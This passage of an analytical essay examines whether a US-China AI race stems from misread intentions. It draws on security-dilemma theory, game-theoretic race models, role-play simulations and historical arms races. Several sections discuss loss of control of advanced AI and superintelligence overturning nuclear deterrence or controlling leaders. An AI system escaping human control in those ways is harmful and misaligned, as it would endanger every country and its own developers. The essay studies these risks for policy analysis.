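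Glaser also accepts that peaceful states may need offensive weapons to protect distant allies, retake lost territory or deter an attack by threatening to strike back. Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones therefore does not always reveal which states are greedy. Glaser also cites an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that, over broad historical periods, the frequency of war has not followed the offense-defense balance as the theory predicts.

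### What if the rival really is greedy?

Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that theorists of the security dilemma had paid too little attention to greedy states, which he thought caused most conflict. In his view, there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists. A country that faces a greedy state has good reason to arm, and an accurate view of that state's intentions would only confirm this.

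Glaser agrees that a greedy rival changes a security seeker's incentives. Weakening the rival or taking its territory may make the security seeker safer, so its preferences become those of the prisoner's dilemma instead of the assurance game. Some game theorists told Glaser that a player's payoffs should not depend on the kind of opponent, and he conceded that a better treatment would need a game with several periods.

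But Glaser rejects the conclusion that insecurity stops mattering when a state is greedy. Restraint can tempt a state that is both greedy and insecure, but it can also calm it, and either effect may be larger. He argues that unilateral concessions are always a mistake only when the greedy state already feels secure.

Accurate beliefs could stop only the part of a race that comes from fear. A state that is both insecure and greedy might give up the arms it bought out of fear if it learned that its rival was peaceful, but it would keep the arms it wanted for conquest, and its rival would still have to defend itself against those. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies the distinction between greedy and insecure rivals to American policy toward China and Russia.

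### Racing with nothing left to learn

Two states can have an arms race even if each knows exactly what the other wants. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models one in these steps:

1. In each period, two identical states decide whether to add a unit of arms to their stocks.
2. Each sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack.
3. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, and the winner takes over the loser.
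4. If neither attacks, they keep their arms and move on to the next period.

Both states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still, then stop and live in peace. If each has *a* units, one extra unit gives an advantage of (*a* + 1)/*a*. An attacker needs *m* times the defender's arms to win, so the states stop at the first whole number above 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, each side builds one unit. If it needs twice as many, each builds two. By the same formula, each builds three if the attacker needs 1.5 times as many, and 11 if it needs 1.1 times as many. If the attacker only has to match the defender, the race never ends, although neither side attacks.

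The stopping point also rises with how much a state can build before its rival notices. If each state could secretly add two units at a time instead of one, they would build twice as much before they felt safe. In a richer version of the model, the stopping point is also higher when states are greedier or war is less costly. If reaching it would cost too much, the two states fight at the start.

This race involves no misperception, but it does depend on some greed, because each state would conquer the other if it could. A little greed can be enough, since when leaders care a great deal about the future, even a small yearly gain from conquest outweighs the one-time cost of another unit of arms.

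Fearon then pairs a greedy state with a security seeker, and each knows the other's type. On average, the security seeker builds more arms. It needs them to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it will not be able to use. An observer who assumed that the more heavily armed side was the aggressor would often be wrong.

### Does AI favour attackers or whoever arrives first?

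In terms of Fearon's model, people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage think a small lead would be enough to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this might happen. AI systems could help build better ones, so that a lead of a few months grew into an enormous one before the rival could respond. The leader might then use its systems to find and destroy the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defense. Writers including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned of such threats to nuclear deterrence.

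Jervis points out that when countries deter each other by threatening each other's cities, a state with a perfect missile defense would be free to attack because its own population would be safe. For the same reason, an AI system that only defended its owner could still frighten everyone else.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon disputes that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not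 stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

If a defender's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, economic and technological superiority is much less useful in war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to invade. Fearon compares war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about the issue. On this view, a nuclear power that came second in an AI race would be poorer and at some military disadvantage, but it could still protect its most important interests.

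Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders in conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting are especially dangerous to troops crossing open ground. Hacking may also make both sides less sure that a complicated attack will work. He allows for exceptions, particularly in the short run. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could clear all hostile software from its own military networks while shutting down its enemy's would also have a large advantage.

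Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance between offense and defense may change as both sides invest more, even if the technology stays the same. In many kinds of conflict, they expect growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later. In software, for example, when both sides search only a little for flaws in a program, the attacker has a good chance of finding one that the defender has missed, but when both search very thoroughly, the defender can find and repair nearly all of them. AI that made searching easy could therefore produce a dangerous period before it made computer systems safer.

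Fearon's case is stronger for AI that has to work through sensors, factories and armies much like today's than for superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can test. He argues that there is little point in debating a technology that might do anything the laws of physics permit, and admits he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

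Even if Fearon is right, some racing would continue. He expects countries to respond to any threat to their nuclear weapons by building more of them or hiding them better, which would be costly and dangerous in itself. His argument concerns military conquest and coercion, but a government might also race because it wanted the economic growth that advanced AI could bring or feared losing influence over other countries.

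For now, AI seems to belong in the top row of Jervis's table, where preparations for attack and defense look alike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that the civilian and military uses of AI are closely connected and often work the same way. The disagreement is about the column, which depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. If defense keeps the advantage, the United States and China are in the second world, and correcting their beliefs about each other could stop much of the racing. If a small lead is decisive, they are in the first world, and each would have to be almost certain of the other's intentions before it could safely hold back.

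### Mistakes about the technology

Leaders may understand each other's intentions perfectly and still race because they are wrong about AI. Suppose A knows there is an 80% chance that B will hold back, but values racing alone at 12 because it assumes it can control whatever it builds. In fact, whenever either country races, there is a one-in-four chance of creating a system that nobody controls, an outcome each country values at −8. Including that risk changes the payoffs, lowering the expected value of racing alone to 7.

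| A's payoff from | What A believes | What is true on average |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 10 | 10 |
| Racing alone | 12 | 7 |
| Both racing | 4 | 1 |
| Holding back alone | 0 | −2 |

A races because it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The true payoffs make it an assurance game, in which A should hold back if it is at least 50% confident that B will too, and it is that confident. All of A's race effort therefore comes from its mistake about the technology, and the misperception component is zero. The one-in-four risk of losing control is invented, like the other numbers, but Rendall and colleagues think loss of control is the danger that most distinguishes an AI race from earlier arms races.

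Reading B's private papers would not correct this error. If both governments had made it, reading each other's papers might reinforce it, since each would find that the other's experts had reached the same conclusion.

Mistakes about the technology can also make leaders hold back. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme but also less likely to guard against losing control. If such leaders came to believe, correctly, that a small lead would be decisive, they could start a race.

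These mistakes are hard to avoid because AI is difficult to measure. Countries can use satellites to count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI systems are imprecise, and a country may not know that hackers have compromised its own military networks. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. A false belief that a rival can destroy one's nuclear weapons may be as dangerous as a true one, because it creates the same pressure to act first in a crisis. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, whatever it can really do.

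Some beliefs about technology can partly come true because people hold them. Jervis saw this in the debate over whether the United States needed as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. If both governments believed the larger arsenal gave an advantage in a crisis, the side that had it would stand firm and the other would be more likely to back down, even if the extra weapons had no military use. He thought Washington could weaken this effect by insisting that the difference was meaningless. Likewise, if the American or Chinese government tells the world that AI leadership will decide who dominates, it may give its rival more leverage if the rival gets ahead.

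Experts disagree about whether racing faster would help clear up such errors. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten this period and give both sides a common understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety and the consequences will grow as systems improve. Kreps's argument depends on the race staying open, but if two countries each believe a small lead would be decisive, both have a strong reason to hide their progress.

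## Do models of AI races show that better information helps?

Whether better information helps depends on what the racers learn. Models of technology races mainly cover what each side knows about the other's capabilities, and in some of them that knowledge makes a disaster more likely. Learning that a rival means no harm can have a quite different effect, but these models offer only indirect evidence about it.

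### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI.

1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
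4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so taking fewer safety precautions helps a team little.

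Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for three situations, in which the teams know nothing about anyone's capability (even their own), know only their own, or know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
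| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When both teams' capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. With enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25. If it were any more careful, its rival could win by dropping nearly all precautions. The leader then has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. A team that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

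The last row shows an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know neither capability are never less safe than the others, but this ignorance is hard to arrange. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that constantly test their models are probably closer to the cases where teams know at least their own capability.

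The paper suggests that teams might keep what they know secret when enmity or µ is high, but it acknowledges that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

### When the weaker side can win

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, with nearly the same choices and payoffs as before, but a lead only improves a state's chance of winning. How much it helps depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race. By their formula, a state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and over 99% of the time when it is 10.

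Decisiveness here means how reliably a lead wins the race, which is separate from how much the winner gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, because everyone can see how effort turns into results. They expect it to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By this reasoning, a race to scale up familiar AI methods would be more decisive than one that depends on an unknown breakthrough.

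In their model, making capabilities public has two opposite effects. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead would settle it. In most races, then, two states are safer when each knows both capabilities than when each knows only its own. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to very decisive races.

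More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves. The danger grows if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by deploying its own unsafe version. Each state's precautions then protect both states, so neither has enough reason to take them.

### When the laggard catches up

A preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, models two states over time. Their technical knowledge grows by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy a version now. A more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the model assumes that both states know how capable each is. It therefore can't compare the effects of having more or less information, but it shows what well-informed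 rivals might do.

A close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners because it sees no other way to win, so the risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it does not cut corners, and the risk rises if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may think that cheating is the only way to win. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Hatz (2025), mentions the danger of closely matched competitors but not the cases where the risk falls as the laggard catches up.

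Safety research can also backfire in the model. If a powerful version becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have deployed a weaker version may switch to the powerful one, which may raise the overall risk. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always help.

A leader may also be able to trade its knowledge for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep the bargain without anyone to enforce it.

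### Knowing what a rival can do and what it wants

A state can judge a rival's intentions correctly and still race because it is wrong about the rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, in which the United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, and he could say so without revising his opinion of Hitler's aims.

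Intentions enter these models through enmity, which is how much a state minds losing. That depends partly on what it expects the winner to do. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think Russia might. Presumably Britain has little fear of what the United States would do with the weapon.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can give a rough idea of how much danger a false fear might add, although the paper does not use it this way. Suppose µ is 2, both capabilities are public, and two states each believe that a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity is then 1, and the chance of disaster is 42%. Now suppose the winner would in fact treat the loser well enough to make losing only half as bad as a disaster. If both states learned this, and each knew that the other had, enmity would fall to 0.5 and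 the chance of disaster to 23%. The false fear therefore accounted for nearly half the danger. The rest would remain because each state would still rather win.

Accurate beliefs could also make disaster more likely. If the states began with enmity of 0.5 and correctly learned that the winner would dominate the loser, the chance of disaster would rise from 23% to 42%.

These figures measure carelessness rather than the amount of racing, because states in the first two models cannot agree to stop and choose only how carefully to race. Estimating how much racing would end if beliefs were accurate requires a model in which both sides can hold back, as they can in the assurance game.

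### Would either country rather win than see both hold back?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats the United States and China as players in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Each country chooses whether to develop superintelligence and will race only if it expects the other to.

They begin with two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

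- **War.** A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the system was ready.
- **Loss of control.** To give one country such a lead, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. An uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it.
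- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman's example gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance (about 11%) that the other will too. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. (Their table lists the two countries' payoffs in an unusual order. If it were read in the usual order, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.)

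The threshold is low because the chosen payoff for mutual restraint is large. If that payoff were 2.5 instead of 10, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each country would need to be 67% confident that the other would show restraint.

Another of their examples requires much more trust. The American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. If the true chance of China building were 5%, the government's mistake about China would account for all of its race effort.

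*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from a prisoner's dilemma. According to a summary by RAND, the American research organisation that published the study, Washington and Beijing could each develop AGI as fast as possible for fear of giving the other a decisive edge. Or they could decide that the risks of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first, which would open the way to cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper (Root, 2026), also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the game leads both to sabotage each other.

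The two readings differ over whether a country would rather race alone than have both countries hold back. A country that would rather race alone is in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round it will race even if it trusts its rival to hold back. If it prefers that both hold back, better information about its rival may be enough to stop it from racing.

Whether better information helps depends on how much a country would gain by winning and how likely its victory is to end in disaster. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, disaster is worth 0, and winning with the AI under control is worth 20. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 10% values racing alone at 18 and would rather race, while one that puts it at 60% values racing alone at 8 and would prefer mutual restraint. If winning were worth only 12, a government would prefer mutual restraint at any risk above about 17%.

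Katzke and Futerman reply, in effect, that the risk rises with the size of the prize, because the sudden leap that would make victory so valuable would also make the system harder to control and give the rival more reason to attack. But they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and they say any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer restraint. That conclusion does not follow for a government that values victory enough to accept a small risk.

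Their argument assumes that governments care mainly about survival, and it is weaker if they don't. A government that mainly wants security gains little from dominating a rival that was going to hold back anyway, but a greedy one may gain a great deal. The greedy government could therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a trust dilemma, so choosing which game to model is partly a judgement about intentions, although it looks like one about technology.

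Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two readings:

- whether developers can keep control of their systems as the systems improve
- whether AI is likely to advance in a sudden leap or gradually enough for a rival to keep up
- whether a rival could detect a project in time to attack it, and would take the risk
- how a government behaves when it believes its rival is holding back

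The last would be the most direct. A government in a trust dilemma would slow down, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would press its advantage.

### What happened when people played out the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, a team chose two policy actions and how to spend its research effort, and it could keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

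Players tended to portray the Chinese government as steady and at least as careful about safety as the American government. The Chinese company usually acted together with its government, while American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge. Companies generally stressed safety when talking to governments but cut corners on it as the race neared its end. In almost every session, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. None delayed because of immediate safety concerns.

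In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Players feared that the winner would impose its power and values on everyone else, and no treaty guaranteed that the losing countries could keep governing themselves. They attacked even when the leader had taken great care over safety, since its precautions against accidents gave little evidence of how it would treat the countries it had beaten.

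Learning more about the leader could also bring on an attack. In one example, China and Tencent find out through published research or spying that Alphabet is pursuing the most advanced AI in the game, and they launch a cyber operation to stop it. They have learned about Alphabet's capabilities but nothing reassuring about how the United States would use those capabilities.

Agreements to slow down or develop the technology together were rare. When players made one, the facilitator sometimes asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome depended on a promise that both democratic and non-democratic governments would survive. They also recognised that it would be hard to make the winner keep it.

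Katzke and Futerman cite these games to support their view that a country falling behind might attack. But role-play is weak evidence about governments. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. None of the listed in-person sessions took place in China. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so the portrayals of Chinese leaders may be no more reliable. Players may have portrayed China as careful more because of their interest in AI safety than because of anything they knew about Beijing.

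The design of the game also affected the results. The facilitators describe it as implicitly zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), which encourages deception. Sessions lasted less than five hours on average. Players could break an agreement on the last turn without risking retaliation, and they did not have to live through the wars they started. The facilitators had also helped to create the game and judged the players' actions. They then wrote the paper largely from memory, with documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

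## How far did past arms races rest on misread rivals?

Historians can check some past fears against what the rival was doing. In the early 1940s, American scientists thought they were racing Germany to an atomic bomb. In the late 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Both beliefs were false, yet the American bomb and missile programmes continued after the truth came out. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own.

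### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the physicists who pressed for an American bomb had fled Hitler. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the Alsos Mission*, the scientists and administrators of the Manhattan Project spent most of the war convinced that they were racing Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might start dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States could. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did.

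That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. According to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), it did so because Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists involved thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

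The German physicists, by contrast, underestimated the Allied programme. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten of them, interned in England, who believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. If both sides had judged each other accurately, the American programme might have moved more slowly and the German one faster.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany had no atomic weapons. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but would not rule one out while some reports still suggested otherwise. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes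 French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, as later calling these papers irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time, however, he wanted more confirmation, and Groves seems to have had doubts until the spring of 1945.

Almost nobody stopped working on the bomb. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, recalls leaving the Los Alamos laboratory in December 1944 because his reason for working there no longer applied. Colleagues who stayed most often told him they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his example could not influence anyone. The threat of a German bomb was not replaced by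 a Japanese one, because, as CERN Courier notes, everyone at the laboratory knew Japan lacked the resources to build one.

### Why the bomb project continued

The project had acquired other purposes well before the German threat disappeared. In a 1995 article on the choice of targets, Arjun Makhijani found that in May 1943 a senior committee was already discussing where to use the first bomb. Most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, because they thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. When Groves (1945) set out the weapon's purpose in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he wrote of ending the war sooner and of the safety that a continued American lead would bring. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets,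 although Rotblat published this recollection some forty years later.

Officials also had to account for the money. Spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, put the total at $1.2 billion by February 1945 and the workforce at 120,000. He reported growing impatience in Congress, where one member was threatening to demand an investigation. The following month James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Another War Department official joked that Congress would investigate nothing else if the project failed, but wouldn't investigate it at all if it succeeded.

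Makhijani concludes that by late 1944 the Manhattan Project had a momentum that no longer depended on Germany. But a government with no budget or reputation to protect might also have continued. Suppose a bomb costs 100 to build, and is worth 150 if Germany may be building one but only 50 if it is not. A government that knew from the start that Germany was not building one would not begin. If it found out after spending 80, it would finish, because the remaining 20 would buy a bomb worth 50. Fear of Congress changes the outcome only if it makes officials finish a project that is worth less than its remaining cost. The records show that officials had this fear, but not that they would have stopped without it, since they also expected the bomb to shorten the war with Japan.

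The Allies judged Hitler's aims correctly, but they were wrong about whether he had decided to build a bomb in time for the war and how far his scientists had got. Much of the early American effort therefore rested on misread intentions if "intentions" includes what a rival has decided to build, but almost none of it did if the word means only what a rival ultimately wants.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans concluded that it also led in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. An estimate from early 1960 was 140 to 200 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign.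 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about missiles he did not have.

The missile gap actually favoured the United States. Belfield and Ruhl quote the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who wrote that the official 1961 estimate was four Soviet ICBMs to about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, all below the American figure. The US Army and Navy had earlier doubted that the Soviets were ahead, without much effect. Photographs from spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, largely settled the matter within about a year. In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones.

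The buildup continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and another 656 missiles on submarines. Satellites had corrected the estimate of existing Soviet forces, but they could not show what the Soviet Union planned to build. In a 1967 speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained that he had known in 1961 that the Soviet force was small, but also that Soviet factories could enlarge it quickly. He had no evidence that they would, and bought the extra missiles as insurance. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so many.

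Domestic politics may also have raised the number of missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam writes that White House aides argued at a meeting that 450 missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was requesting. In Halberstam's account, McNamara agreed but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The military chiefs wanted 3,000. Halberstam gave no source for the exchange, so it is weaker evidence than McNamara's speech. The two accounts are compatible, since McNamara could have wanted some insurance and still have bought more missiles than he thought necessary.

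McNamara believed that the later Soviet buildup was partly a response to the American one, but other analysts have disputed this. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites 1970s work by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who rejected the idea that the United States had driven the race and found that American forecasts of Soviet forces after the missile gap had usually been too low. If he was right, officials corrected their overestimate of Soviet forces and then began to underestimate them, and McNamara's insurance looks less wasteful.

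### Soviet biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that concealed a much larger weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments became suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. They began to grasp the programme's size only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

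In this case American restraint was sincere, but the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. Soviet leaders may have disbelieved the Americans, or believed them and taken advantage.

Some evidence suggests that the Soviets did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their programme better. They had some reason to think so, because nobody inspected American laboratories and the army's old weapons centre continued defensive research, which the treaty allowed. American counterintelligence may have added to their suspicion. The historian Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was also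 a weak signal, because he thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, and a greedy government could have given them up for the same reason.

Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders saw an opportunity. They approved the expansion around the time they signed the ban, and their scientists used genetic engineering to look for weapons no country had ever had. The programme was also so secret that it could do little to deter an American attack. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites and saw no sign of a weapons programme. By his account, officials in Moscow then wanted a report that the Americans had one.

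Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, so he can describe what its staff believed but not what the leadership thought when it approved the expansion. The staff also had a motive to believe in an American programme, because it justified their own. His testimony therefore does not establish whether the leaders were afraid or wanted an advantage. Proof of American restraint might have persuaded frightened leaders to stop, but it would have made the programme more attractive to leaders who wanted an advantage, since they would have known that they alone had the weapons.

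### Jervis's verdict on the Cold War

Jervis asked in 2001 whether the Cold War as a whole was a security dilemma. He distinguished an ordinary security dilemma, which rests on mistrust that the two sides could overcome, from a "deep" one. In a deep security dilemma, both sides might give up the chance to expand in exchange for safety, but something other than mistrust prevents this. Power may be shifting between them, events elsewhere may be beyond their control, or each may need so much to feel safe that the other cannot. If each side feels secure only with the larger army, for example, no agreement can satisfy both, even if both are honest. Groves expressed such a requirement in his memorandum, which tied American safety to a continued lead in atomic weapons.

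In one version of the deep dilemma, the conflict is between social systems, and each side feels threatened by the other's existence. Jervis thought this was the most favourable description the evidence allowed. He believed Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so a friendly United States would have been a problem for Stalin. Jervis could not imagine any reasonable American offer that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons while capitalists knew how to build them. The United States did propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, but according to one study Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

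Stalin's successors were less fearful but did not accept the existing order. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, Kennedy asked Khrushchev that the contest of ideas stay clear of both countries' vital interests. Khrushchev answered that communism would spread because history was moving that way, and that conflict was inevitable if Washington tried to stop it. American leaders would have preferred to keep the existing order, but they did not think it could last, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. To Soviet leaders, this looked the same as expansion. Jervis doubted that even the best diplomacy could have ended the Cold War before Mikhail Gorbachev stopped seeing world politics as class struggle.

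Jervis viewed the arms competition differently. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate after any American attack. From then on, he argued, both governments built weapons mainly because they feared falling behind, not because they sought an advantage to exploit, and the political influence of their armed forces strengthened that fear. In Europe the Soviet army was arranged for attack, although Jervis saw no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States enlarged its nuclear forces in response. A defensive posture would have made the Soviet Union safer, but few of its civilian leaders knew much about the military's plans, and Leonid Brezhnev avoided confronting the generals.

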